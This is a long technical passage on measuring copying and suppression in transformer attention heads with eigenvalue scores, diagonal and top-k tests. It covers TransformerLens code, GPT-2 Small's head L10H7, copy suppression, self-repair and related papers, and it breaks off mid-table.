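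The shared embedding matrix offers part of an explanation. When W_U is the transpose of W_E, and leaving aside the gains and centring, the swap shows that the non-zero eigenvalues of M are those of

W_OV G, where G = W_E W_Eᵀ

If G were a positive multiple of the identity matrix, cI, every nonzero eigenvalue of M would be c times an eigenvalue of W_OV, and the two scores would be equal. Otherwise G weights some directions more than others, so the two scores can differ. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, W_OV has 1 and −2 on its diagonal, G has 4 and 1, and all other entries are zero. The score of W_OV is (1 − 2)/(1 + 2), or −0.33. W_OV G has eigenvalues 4 and −2, so the score of M is 0.33. The head therefore looks like a suppression head when scored from W_OV, but like a copying head when scored from M.

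Centring replaces G with a multiple of the covariance matrix of the token embeddings. This gives more weight to directions in which the embeddings vary a lot between tokens, and removes any component that all tokens share.

Some evidence suggests that G is often far from a multiple of the identity. Elhage and colleagues found that, in their own models with a wide residual stream, embeddings and unembeddings were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. The score of W_OV gives these dimensions, which distinguish tokens, the same weight as the remaining ones, which a head may use to move information that earlier layers computed. The high correlation in GPT-2 Small suggests that most of its heads treat both kinds of dimensions similarly, but an individual head may not. A claim about which logits a head raises or lowers should therefore be based on M.

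### Running the test in TransformerLens

The same notebook contains a worked example under the heading "Eigenvalue Copying Scores". Its calculation amounts to a few lines:

```
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
full = model.embed.W_E @ model.OV @ model.unembed.W_U
eigs = full.eigenvalues
score = eigs.sum(dim=-1).real / eigs.abs().sum(dim=-1)
```

By default, the loading call folds in layer normalisation and centres the unembedding, which covers steps 1 and 2. Step 3 uses W_E, so anyone who wants the effective embedding has to compute it and replace `model.embed.W_E` with it.

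Here `model.OV` is a `FactoredMatrix`, a class that stores a matrix as two thin factors. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix*, the reference page for the class, gives the same proof as above for taking eigenvalues from BA. The class computes the Frobenius norm from the singular values, which avoids the 2021 bug. The page also warns that the property `AB`, which builds the full matrix, takes a lot of computation and can use a lot of GPU memory.

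The class uses more memory than computing K first. According to its source code, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025), it multiplies the embedding and unembedding into each head's factors separately. For all 144 heads, the two sets of factors take about 3.7 GB, compared with 2.4 MB for K.

Version 3 of TransformerLens recommends loading models through a new class, `TransformerBridge`, which by default keeps the original weights, without folding or centring them. A script that changes only its loading call will therefore compute a different score. The script has to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading to restore the old processing. Code that uses `HookedTransformer` still runs.

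TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* lists the settings of that call. They bear on the score as follows:

| Setting | Default | Effect on the eigenvalue score |
|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | On | Includes the gains (step 1) |
| `center_writing_weights` | On | Removes the mean over the residual stream (step 1) |
| `center_unembed` | On | Centres M over the vocabulary (step 2) |
| `fold_value_biases` | On | None, since it only moves constant offsets |
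| `refactor_factored_attn_matrices` | Off | None, since W_OV stays the same |

The last setting changes the two factors of W_OV but not their product, so it should not affect the score. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* turns it on.

The call changes the weights in place, so we have to reload the model to get the original weights back. The documentation warns against making the call twice. Afterwards, the logits no longer match those of the Hugging Face version. This is expected because centring shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities.

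### Models with a different architecture

Many language models differ from GPT-2 in ways that affect these steps. Other differences, such as rotary position encodings and query-key normalisation, do not affect the OV circuit because they only change where a head attends.

The Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, have separate matrices for W_E and W_U, so K = W_E W_U is no longer symmetric and the score of W_OV is a weaker guide to copying. Suppose a head wrote back exactly the embedding it read. In GPT-2, this would tend to raise the attended token's logit, because the logit is a dot product with that same embedding. With separate matrices, the effect on the logits would be W_U W_E, the same as on the direct path, so the head would tend to promote likely successors of the attended token. To copy, the head has to translate embedding vectors into unembedding vectors, and only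 M captures this translation.

When a model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the main reason for using the effective embedding no longer applies. W_E is then the natural first choice, though the first MLP layer may still change how the model represents a token.

Many newer models replace layer normalisation with RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean. For these models we still fold in the gains, but we must leave out the two lines that subtract row means. The mean of a residual-stream vector can carry information here, so removing it would change what the head does. Centring over the vocabulary is still correct because it depends only on the softmax.

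OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises at a different point in the layer from GPT-2, so its normalisation gains fold into different matrices. If a model normalises the attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, those gains fold into W_O.

**Shared value weights.** In grouped-query attention, several heads share one W_K and one W_V, but each has its own W_Q and W_O. The conversion code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* therefore splits the value weights by the number of key-value heads and the output weights by the full number of heads. A model with 32 heads and 8 value matrices still has 32 OV circuits, and we have to pair each W_O with the W_V of its group. Heads in a group read the same 64 or 128 numbers from a token, but they can have opposite scores. For example, if one head's W_O were the negative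 of another's, the first would suppress what the second copies.

DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models compress keys and values together, then expand them for each head. Each head's W_V is therefore the product of a compression matrix and an expansion matrix, with any normalisation between the two handled as in step 1. TransformerLens does not provide the usual separate query, key and value inputs for these models.

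**Scaled embeddings.** Google's Gemma models multiply their embeddings by √d_model. This factor cancels out of the score but multiplies the trace. We can therefore compare traces between two models only if we treat such factors the same way in both.

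## Finding copying heads

To find copying heads, we compute the eigenvalue score of every head in a model and examine the highest-scoring ones. Elhage and colleagues first did this in an attention-only model with one layer of 12 heads. This case is the easiest to check because no other layer changes what a head reads or processes its output. Apart from normalisation, M therefore describes everything the head does to the logits once we know where it attends. They plotted a histogram of the scores and judged 10 of the 12 heads to be copying significantly. They warn that this count assumes the eigenvalues are a reliable summary, but they reached the same conclusion by reading the largest entries of the matrices.

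### What the heads in a one-layer model copy

This reading involved picking a source token, then listing the outputs that it raises most and the tokens from which the head attends to it most strongly. In one example, described in the reading notes *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, the source token is "perfect". The head attends to it strongly from "are", "looks", "is" and "provides". Attending to it raises "perfect" most, followed by "super", "absolute" and "pure". So if "perfect" has already appeared in a text, the head pushes the model towards using it again after "looks", where the word would fit.

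Elhage and colleagues found that in most heads of their one-layer models, the OV circuit copies any token the head attends to, and the QK circuit attends only to tokens that could plausibly come next. The eigenvalue score covers only the OV circuit, so a head with a score near 1 may copy very little if it almost always attends to a default position.

Some copying is specific to a notation. An earlier "lambda" helps the model complete "$\lambda", the LaTeX code for the Greek letter. An earlier "nbsp" helps it complete ">&nbsp", which contains the HTML code for a non-breaking space.

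A subtler kind of copying involves words that the tokenizer splits differently when no space precedes them. The name " Ralph", with a leading space, is one token. At the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark, the name has no leading space and splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialize in such cases. At "R", they attend back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". This copying appears in M as an off-diagonal entry, in the column of " Ralph" and the row of "alph". Because the entry adds nothing to the sum of the eigenvalues, a scan by score can miss it.

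The same matrices also contain large entries unrelated to copying. When "Israel" appears earlier in the text, for example, the model predicts "nes" after "K", as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. Elhage and colleagues note that one head may have a weight of zero because another head attends to the same token and does the same job, so the model may still copy a token that one head fails to copy.

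### Two more tests on the same matrix

Elhage and colleagues suggest two other ways to measure copying using M. The first uses the diagonal to count how many tokens raise their own logit. The second, the top-k test, measures how often a token is among the k outputs whose logits it raises most. With k = 1, the token has to raise its own logit more than any other. A larger k allows for variants of the same word, with a capital letter or without a space.

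An invented head with a vocabulary of four tokens shows how the tests can differ. Each column of its matrix already sums to zero, so centring would not change the matrix.

| | Attends to " cat" | Attends to " Cat" | Attends to "(" | Attends to ")" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in " cat" | 3 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Change in " Cat" | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Change in "(" | −2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Change in ")" | −2 | −2 | 3 | −2 |

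The eigenvalues are 5, −2, 0 and 0. The three tests give these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Eigenvalue score | 3/7, or about 0.43 |
| Tokens that raise their own logit | 3 of 4 |
| Tokens that raise their own logit most (k = 1) | 1 of 4 |
| Tokens among the two outputs they raise most (k = 2) | 3 of 4 |

The eigenvector for the eigenvalue 5 is (7, 3, −5, −5), which contrasts the two words with the two brackets. The score is positive mainly because words raise the logits of words relative to those of brackets, and brackets, on the whole, do the reverse. Unlike the score, the diagonal shows that ")" lowers its own logit. It also shows how uneven the copying is, since the entry for " cat" is 3 and the other three sum to zero, so " cat" accounts for the whole trace.

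A token can raise its own logit and still become less likely, as an earlier example showed. This can happen here with "(", which raises the logit of ")" more than its own. The top-k test with k = 1 rules this out. If attending to a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, its probability cannot fall, whatever the logits were before.

With k = 2, the test again counts "(" as copied, even though the output it raises most is the closing bracket, not another form of "(". A larger k allows related tokens, as well as variants, to rank above the token itself, so it helps to read the most-raised outputs for a few dozen tokens.

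The tests also have different chance baselines. In a random matrix, about half of the diagonal entries are positive. The probability that a token is among its own top k outputs by chance is k divided by the vocabulary size, which is 0.02% for k = 10 in GPT-2 Small. Even a top-10 share of a few percent is therefore far above chance. McDougall and colleagues reversed the test for the suppression head L10H7 and found that 84.7% of tokens were among the ten outputs lowered most when the head attended to them.

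The top-k test is also less sensitive to how we prepare the weights, because neither centring nor layer normalisation changes the ranking within a column. Centring can change the sign of a diagonal entry, and either operation can change the eigenvalue score. All three tests still depend on the choice of input vectors.

With U, V and E prepared as in the previous section, both tests take a few lines:

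```
A = U @ W_O                             # 50,257 x 64
B = V @ E                               # 64 x 50,257
diag = row sums of A * transpose(B)     # entry-by-entry product
share_positive = mean(diag > 0)

for each token j in a random sample:
    column = A @ B[:, j]
    rank[j] = number of entries greater than column[j]
share_top_k = mean(rank < k)
```

Computing the diagonal of M takes only 64 multiplications per token. The top-k test requires a full column of M for each token, but a random sample of 1,000 tokens is enough to estimate the share of tokens that pass to within about three percentage points.

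In their one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that the diagonal entries tended strongly to be positive and that all the tests indicated copying. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the score and the average diagonal entry always have the same sign. Agreement with the top-k test is better evidence, because that test compares each diagonal entry with the rest of its column.

### Why there is no threshold for the score

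Elhage and colleagues do not settle on a definition of a copying matrix or give a score above which a head counts as copying. They keep the eigenvalue score because it agrees with the other tests and with their reading of the matrices. In the TransformerLens demo notebook, Neel Nanda calls the score "a bit of a hack" that works well in practice. He presents the link between copying and positive eigenvalues mostly as an empirical fact.

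A threshold based on chance alone could separate trained structure from noise, but it wouldn't show that a head copies. A score of 0.1 is already several standard deviations from zero under the earlier estimate for random weights. The invented head above scores 0.43, yet only one of its four tokens raises its own logit more than the other tokens' logits.

A threshold from one model would not apply to another either. Centring the unembedding, or using the effective embedding instead of W_E, can shift every score in a model. The score also doesn't measure the size of a head's effect. It therefore makes more sense to rank the heads within one model, making the same choices for all of them, and look for a gap in the ranking. We can then check the trace, the diagonal and the top-k share of the heads above the gap. If there is no gap, the number of copying heads depends on where we set the cutoff,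 so a report of the scan should give the whole distribution of scores.

### From a high score to an induction head

A small example of such a follow-up comes from 2026. The LessWrong author whose "copying score" was mentioned earlier trained a character-level transformer on texts by Nietzsche, with six layers of four heads each. One head in the last layer, B5H0, scored 0.615, and the next-highest head scored 0.35.

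The author took B5H0 to be the only candidate. The gap between its score and the runner-up's supports starting there, but the runner-up's score of 0.35 is still about ten standard deviations from what random weights would give, so that head is worth checking in the same way.

B5H0's eigenvectors are a poor guide to what it copies because each one mixes all the characters. Characters with long embedding or unembedding vectors also dominate the mixture, and dividing an eigenvector by a single number can't correct for this. The diagonal of M avoids both problems because each entry belongs to one character, so we can divide it by the lengths of that character's two vectors. This correction made the copying clearer. The quotation mark had the largest self-effect before the correction, 0.594, and still ranked first after it.

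The diagonal also showed that the head copies "(" but suppresses ")". Off the diagonal, attending to "(" raises the logit of ")" by 0.556, and attending to ")" lowers the logit of "(". Together, these entries look like a rule that a closing bracket should follow an opening one, and that neither bracket should follow a closing one. The positive score did not reveal this pattern, and from M alone we might conclude that the head keeps track of brackets.

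The attention patterns did not support that conclusion. On test sentences with brackets, B5H0 attended to the most recent bracket, whether or not it still needed closing. In "A (B (C) D", the first bracket is still open, but the head attended more to the second, which is already closed. The head also didn't pick out unpaired quotation marks. It mostly attended to the character that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Replacing "cat" with "dog" in a test sentence moved its attention from "a" to "o".

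B5H0 therefore appears to be an induction head, which would explain its high score, since induction heads have to copy. In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, all the induction heads scored high on both the OV and QK circuits. M does contain the bracket entries, but the head doesn't attend in the way a rule for closing brackets would require.

The evidence comes from a single tiny model, and the post was its author's first on interpretability. Anyone with the model can recompute the scores and the entries of M directly from the weights. The author identified the head as an induction head using a handful of hand-written prompts, and calls that evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. In one prompt, which contained a repeated passage, the head attended most to an "r" that was not the expected successor. In two others, which contained no repetition, it attended mostly to the first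 position. Induction heads normally do this when they have nothing to match, but it is not evidence that this head is one. A repeated sequence of random characters would be a stronger test.

### Scans of larger models

For GPT-2 Small, TransformerLens's notebook plots the scores from W_OV and from M as two colour maps. It also plots the eigenvalues of L11H11, a last-layer head with a high score on the W_OV map, and they look roughly as they should for a copying head. The direct path to the logits is a good guide to this head's effect because only the last MLP and the final normalisation come between its output and the unembedding.

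The notebook also identifies L5H5 as a strong induction head from its attention on repeated random tokens, but does not compare this with the head's copying score. Induction heads copy by definition, so anyone running the notebook can use L5H5 to check the map. A low score would suggest either a mistake in preparing the weights or copying that depends on something other than the token embedding.

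*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) applies the top-k test to GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2 and Llama 3.1. For copying, it uses k = 1 in the first three and k = 3 in Llama 3.1, whose larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same word. A top-k share from Llama 3.1 is therefore not directly comparable with one from GPT-2. The paper also tests for relations other than copying by checking whether a source token raises the logit of a different, related token, using k = 10, or k = 25 in Llama 3.1.

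The paper uses the effective embedding as input for every model except Llama 3.1 70B, for which the plain embedding gave better results. This suggests trying both inputs on a new model, even one from a family already tested. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) also tests what heads write through their OV matrices, using a copy score to check whether certain heads copy names over the course of training.

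*ReDeEP* ranks all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B with a method that can confuse copying with suppression. To avoid computing eigenvalues, it combines two rankings. The first sorts heads by the absolute value of the trace, largest first. The second uses a set of discs in the complex plane that, by the Gershgorin circle theorem, together contain every eigenvalue. Each row of M gives one disc, centred on the row's diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. *ReDeEP* counts how many of the discs' boundary points are outliers and ranks heads with fewer outliers higher.

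The discs contain little information about the signs of the eigenvalues. In the four-token example, the row for " cat" gives a disc around 3 with radius 6, which reaches from −3 to 9. The other three discs also include both positive and negative numbers. In Llama 2, which has 32,000 tokens, a disc excludes zero only if a token's effect on itself is larger than the effects of the other 31,999 tokens on it combined.

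*ReDeEP* ranks heads by the absolute value of the trace, which discards its sign. A head with a trace of −500 ranks as high as one with a trace of 500, so a strong suppression head can be labelled a "copying head". *ReDeEP* selects the top 32 heads for its experiments. Replacing their attention scores with random noise changed the model's loss more than doing the same to neighbouring heads in the same layers. This shows that the selected heads affect the model's predictions, but suppression heads would too. The distinction matters to the paper's argument that the model hallucinates partly because it loses information that its heads have attended to. *ReDeEP* suggests copy suppression as a possible cause of this information loss, but its ranking cannot distinguish the heads that would cause it from the heads that copy.

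The approximation is also unnecessary, because a computer can find the exact eigenvalues for all 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B in seconds. Each head has dimension 128, so swapping the factors of M gives a 128 by 128 matrix. Keeping the sign of the trace would separate heads that copy on average from heads that suppress.

### Identity heads are not necessarily copying heads

Yamagiwa and colleagues call L4H7 and several heads in the early layers of GPT-2 Small "Identity Heads". The name refers to a head's attention pattern, not to an OV circuit like the perfect copier 2I. In an identity head, each position attends to itself, so the attention pattern is close to a diagonal matrix. L0H3 fits this description best.

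An identity head, which attends mainly to the current token, tends to raise that token's logit if its eigenvalue score is positive and lower it if the score is negative. The heads that Elhage and colleagues suspected of deleting information also attend mainly to the current token, and their W_OV has large negative eigenvalues. To find out whether the identity head L4H7 copies, we would therefore have to compute its score from M.

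The paper's main measure cannot settle this either. It compares the directions in the residual stream that one head writes to with those that another head reads from. Reversing the sign of a head's W_O leaves all of these directions unchanged, yet it turns a copying head into a suppression head. By this measure, L4H7 reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and it writes to directions that many later heads read from. Yamagiwa and colleagues hypothesize that L4H7 relays information between them, although they point out that the residual stream already carries information forward without it.

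They run into the same limit with L10H6. Many of the tokens most closely associated with its output weights relate to politics, but they cannot tell whether the head makes those tokens more likely. They averaged its effects over a large sample of web text but got no clear result, because most of the text had nothing to do with those tokens. The diagonal of M would show directly whether attending to each token raises or lowers that token's logit.

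## Finding heads that suppress the tokens they attend to

Suppression heads should have mostly negative eigenvalues, so we look for them at the bottom of the ranking that has copying heads at the top. If a head's score is negative, we expect that attending to a token lowers that token's logit, on average over the vocabulary. We can't tell from the score which tokens the head suppresses, or whether it lowers other tokens' logits even more. We also can't tell when the head attends to a token that the model was about to repeat, because the score comes from the OV circuit alone.

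L10H7 in GPT-2 Small is the best head for checking these predictions because researchers have measured its effect on the whole vocabulary and on ordinary text.

### Negative name movers and anti-copying heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found L10H7 while studying how GPT-2 Small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer here is " Mary". The model gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences. To find the heads that directly affect the answer, they replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the change reach the logits without passing through any other head.

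Replacing L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 weakened the model's preference for the correct name. These are the three copying heads from the first section, which Wang and colleagues called name movers. Replacing L10H7 or L11H10, which they called negative name movers, strengthened the preference, so these two heads weaken it in the intact model.

They also applied the previous section's top-k test to the heads' OV circuits, restricting it to names. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's W_OV and the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. The name movers passed more than 95% of the time, versus less than 20% for an average head. To test the negative name movers for suppression, they first reversed the sign of W_OV. The name then reached the top five 98% of the time, versus 12% for an average head.

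In 2022, Olsson and colleagues used repeated sequences of random tokens to find similar heads, which they called anti-copying prefix-search heads. Like induction heads, these attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but they lower the attended token's logit instead of raising it. Given "Barack Obama ... Barack", such a head makes " Obama" less likely.

McDougall and colleagues suspected that both groups of heads were doing the same thing. In each experiment, earlier heads predict a token from the context, and a later head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. For heads in GPT-2, Pythia and other models, they measured how strongly each head lowers the logit of the correct name in the name task and of the repeated token in random sequences. Among heads that did both, the two measurements correlated strongly. McDougall and colleagues report that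 L10H7 ranked first on both.

The random sequences contain no names or grammar, so the heads cannot depend on either. But when McDougall and colleagues compared random sequences with ordinary web text instead of the name task, they found that some heads suppress in only one of the two.

### What L10H7 does to each token

To study the OV circuit of L10H7, McDougall and colleagues computed M with the effective embedding as input and ranked each diagonal entry within its column, from most negative to most positive. To check the result on OpenWebText, they took every pair of positions where L10H7 placed more than 10% of its attention, projected what the head moved from the attended token onto the unembedding, and ranked the attended token among all the outputs.

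| Test | Share that passes | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| From M: the token is among the 10 outputs lowered most | 84.70% of the vocabulary | 0.02% |
| From M: the token is in the lowest 5% of outputs | 98.86% of the vocabulary | 5% |
| On web text: the token is among the 10 outputs lowered most | 78.24% of attended pairs | 0.02% |

M leaves out most of the context that earlier layers add on real text, yet the share falls only from 84.70% to 78.24%. For this head, M is therefore a good guide to what happens when the model runs. Context may not account for the whole drop, because the 84.70% figure counts every token in the vocabulary once, while the 78.24% figure counts a token each time the head attends to it.

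When McDougall and colleagues removed L10H7's effect along different paths, most of its effect on the model's loss came through the direct path to the logits, which M describes.

### From ranks to eigenvalues

These results are ranks of diagonal entries. McDougall and colleagues do not report the eigenvalues of L10H7 or L11H10, and their accompanying post, *All's fair in love and love*, gives no eigenvalue score for either head. Anyone who runs TransformerLens's demo notebook can read both heads' scores from its colour maps.

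The ranks do let us predict the sign of the score. After centring, each column has a mean of zero, so an entry in the lowest 5% is negative unless the column is extremely lopsided. About 98.86% of the terms in the trace should therefore be negative. The trace could be positive only if the remaining tokens, fewer than 600, had very large positive entries. This is unlikely because the least suppressed tokens are mostly function words, whose unembedding vectors tend to be short. So we should expect L10H7 to have a negative trace and a negative score.

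The ranks do not determine how close the score is to −1. In the centred cyclic shift, for example, attending to a token raises the next token's logit and slightly lowers all the others. If we also lower the attended token's own logit by a tiny extra amount, it falls more than any other, so the head passes the rank test perfectly. For a realistic vocabulary, however, the head's score is still practically zero.

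A head can also score −1 without suppressing the attended token more than other tokens, which the ranks would show. Suppose we reverse the sign of the earlier head that acts on " he", " him", " she" and " her". Its only non-zero eigenvalue becomes −4 and its score becomes −1, but attending to " he" lowers the logit of " him" exactly as much as that of " he".

To look for suppression heads in a new model, we can therefore start with the lowest-scoring heads and run the top-k test on them in reverse. In the previous section's code, this means counting the entries smaller than `column[j]` instead of the larger ones. McDougall and colleagues point out that most attention heads copy, so we should expect few candidates.

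### Function words and related words

The tokens that L10H7 suppresses least include " of", " the", " in", " to" and " that". McDougall and colleagues also sampled at random from 3,724 tokens (about 7% of the vocabulary) that they did not count as suppressed. The sample contained few nouns and many words such as " utterly", " Before" and " entire".

One reason may be the length of the unembedding vectors. A diagonal entry is the dot product of the head's output and the token's own unembedding vector. If that vector is short, the entry tends to be small, and the entries for other tokens in the column can easily be lower.

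These exceptions hardly affect the eigenvalue score, but they matter more in running text, where function words are among the most common tokens. It is therefore more accurate to say that L10H7 suppresses names and other content words than that it suppresses every token it attends to.

L10H7 also suppresses words related to the one it attends to. In 42% of the pairs that McDougall and colleagues examined on web text, the attended token was among the ten outputs lowered most, but another token was lowered more. In 90% of those cases, the token lowered most was a variant of the attended one. It differed in capitalisation, a leading space or a plural ending, shared the same root, or was the same word split differently by the tokenizer. For example, in a text about America's private prisons, the head attended to " prisons" and lowered " prison" most.

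Related tokens have similar unembedding vectors, so lowering one token's logit tends to lower the others. The average cosine similarity in these cases was 0.52, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. McDougall and colleagues think this explains only part of the effect. The effects on variants, like the copying from " Ralph" to "alph", are off-diagonal entries of M, so they add nothing to the trace.

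### How much of the head's behaviour is copy suppression

A head performs copy suppression only if earlier layers already predict the token whose logit it lowers. To see whether L10H7 does this, McDougall and colleagues first looked at the places in OpenWebText where the head helps most. They found these by replacing the head's output with its average and taking the 5% of predictions that worsened most, which account for half of the head's total benefit.

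They sampled from these predictions and counted one as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- Before L10H7 acts, a token from the context is among the model's ten most likely predictions.
- That token is one of the two to which the head attends most.
- It is among the ten tokens that the head lowers most.

In the sample, 80% met all three. In one text about weak passwords, the model is about to predict a second " Adobe" after "easy-to-guess Adobe". L10H7 attends to the earlier " Adobe" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, " passwords", more likely.

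This sample contains only cases where the head is useful. To cover the other cases, McDougall and colleagues designed a two-part ablation (an experiment that removes part of a model) that deletes everything L10H7 does except copy suppression.

1. The OV part takes the vector that the head moves from each attended token and keeps only its component along that token's unembedding vector. It keeps this component only if it lowers the token's logit.
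2. The QK part keeps the head's output only from the 5% of context tokens that the model most strongly predicts at the current position. It replaces the output from all other tokens with an average.

For the prompt "All's fair in love and", the ablated head can still lower the logit for " love" when it attends to " love", but it can do almost nothing else.

They measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. D_CS is the average divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions under this ablation. D_mean is the average divergence when they replace the head's whole direct effect with its mean. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

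1 − D_CS / D_mean

For L10H7 this is 76.9%. The OV part alone gives 81.1%, and the QK part alone gives 95.2%.

The result depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Net change in loss | 82% |
| Absolute change in loss | 45% |

When the net change in loss is calculated, increases at some positions cancel decreases at others. This matters for L10H7 because removing the head improves the model's prediction almost as often as it worsens it. Measured by the absolute change in loss, which avoids this cancelling, copy suppression explains less than half of what the head does. McDougall and colleagues attribute the low figure to the many positions where the head is of little use. In the 1% of cases with the largest changes in loss, the share rises to 73.3%.

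KL divergence also gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. If L10H7 changes the logit of an unlikely but correct token, the loss changes but the divergence barely does. KL divergence therefore favours an ablation that keeps only the head's effect on strongly predicted tokens.

Ordinary heads can score well above zero on these tests, which is a second reason not to read 76.9% as a measure of how specialised L10H7 is. McDougall and colleagues applied the same procedure to every head in the last three layers. L10H7 had the highest share, but the OV and QK parts also preserved more than 50% of the effect of many other heads. L10H7's top rank is therefore better evidence of copy suppression than the percentage itself.

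### Suppression heads and self-repair

When researchers remove one component of a model, later components often change their output and make up for part of the loss. Suppression heads contribute to this self-repair without any special mechanism. In the name task, the name movers write " Mary" into the residual stream, and L10H7 and L11H10 respond by attending to " Mary" and lowering its logit. Without the name movers, these two heads have much less to suppress and stop lowering " Mary", so its logit drops by less than the name movers had contributed.

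McDougall and colleagues measured this by removing the three name movers and recording each later component's contribution to the difference between the two names' logits. If component c contributed x_c before the removal and y_c after it, its share of the repair is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

where the sum runs over all later components. L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%.

They also checked that the name movers control where the two heads attend, by replacing the name movers' contribution to the heads' input with one from a sentence with unrelated names. Both heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with a difference of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

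Part of the remaining repair comes from backup heads. These are copying heads that normally don't attend to " Mary" because the name movers' output prevents it. When that output is missing, they attend to " Mary" and copy it.

Suppression heads also compensate for one another. If we remove L10H7, the prediction it would have suppressed reaches the next layer, where L11H10 suppresses it instead. Removing a single head can therefore make both copying and suppression look weaker than they are. The eigenvalue score avoids this problem because it depends only on fixed weights.

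### Wrong answers or any copied answer

L10H7 and L11H10 also affect how GPT-2 handles false statements. Given "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", the model usually repeats " Indonesian". Ortu and colleagues found that the model gives the true answer more often if we increase these two heads' attention to the false one. They suggested that the heads suppress false answers.

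*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen et al., 2025) tested this against the simpler explanation that the heads suppress anything the model is about to copy. The paper first repeated the experiment on 10,000 prompts, multiplying the heads' attention to the false answer by α. GPT-2 gave the true answer to 412 prompts at α = 1, which leaves attention unchanged, and to 5,274 at α = 10.

They then replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one, so that the model only had to repeat a correct statement. Increasing the heads' attention still reduced GPT-2's share of correct answers to below 90% at α = 5 and below 70% at α = 10, which suggests that the heads don't suppress only falsehoods. In Pythia-6.9B, increasing the attention of three similar heads by a factor of 10 also reduced the share to less than 70%. That model mostly answered " the" or " also" instead.

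Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general. The structure of M supports this, because a token's column is the same whether the sentence containing it is true or false. To suppress only falsehoods, a head would have to attend selectively or use information that earlier layers had added at the token's position. Multiplying the attention by α multiplies the column's direct effect by the same factor, whether the statement is true or false.

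The rise in true answers is also weaker evidence of factual knowledge than it looks. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence contains the correct answer, so the model can copy it. At α = 10, GPT-2 answered 71% of these prompts correctly, but only 23% of the others.

Campregher and colleagues also grouped the prompts by the kind of answer, such as a place, a language or an organisation. In GPT-2, the most influential heads had the same direction of effect in every group. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, heads L18H10 and L24H5 supported the copied answer in some groups and opposed it in others, so their average effect was close to zero. If M shows the same pattern, such a head could have an eigenvalue score near zero. Averaging the diagonal separately for names, languages and other groups of tokens would reveal the pattern.

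### Why suppression heads form

McDougall and colleagues discuss three theories of why a model would have a head that undoes the effects of other heads, but they call all three speculative.

The first is that suppression heads prevent overconfidence. Once a model gives a token a probability close to 1, raising its logit further barely reduces the loss if the token is correct and increases it a lot if the token is wrong. Wang and colleagues had similarly guessed that negative name movers help the model hedge. In support, McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in GPT-2 Small concentrate probability on fewer tokens, while L10H7, L11H10 and L8H10 spread it out. By comparing the model's probabilities with how often it is right, they also found that these three heads reduce its overconfidence.

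They write that removing the direct effect of L10H7 turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. This does not fit the rest of their account, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. They also note that better calibration could be a side effect of suppression and not the reason for it.

According to the second theory, suppression heads correct naive copying. Most words are more likely to appear in a text after they have appeared once. Early layers may learn to predict repetition too readily, and later heads would then lower the logits of words that don't fit, such as a second " love" in "All's fair in love and".

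The third theory is that suppression heads cancel a bias toward repeating the current token, which arises in models that share one matrix between the embedding and the unembedding. In these models, each token's effect on its own logit along the direct path W_U W_E is the dot product of its embedding with itself, which is large and positive. Consistent with this theory, the strongest suppression heads McDougall and colleagues found are in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's GPT-2 models, which all share the matrix. But Pythia models also have suppression heads and use separate matrices, so the theory cannot be the whole explanation.

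The weak suppression of function words doesn't help to choose between these theories. Models have little reason to copy function words naively, and their short vectors lead to both less confident predictions and smaller diagonal entries in W_U W_E.

#### Evidence from training

If suppression corrects naive copying, copying should appear no later in training than suppression. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) examined this with the same name task, using checkpoints from the training of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three models temporarily prefer the wrong name, the one that occurs twice. At its lowest point, the 160M model chooses the correct name only 31.7% of the time.

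At this stage, some heads already copy the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with an average over sentences without a repeated name, all three models moved towards the correct answer. When they changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads' support shifted to the new name, as we would expect if they were copying.

They then took the head that most lowers the repeated name's logit in each fully trained model and traced it back through training. The table shows the head's attention to the second mention of the name, followed by its output projected onto the name's unembedding vector. A negative projection means the head lowers the name's logit.

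| Model and head | At the lowest point | At the next checkpoint | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, L8H9 | 0.009, −0.03 | 0.849, −1.34 | 0.934, −6.22 |
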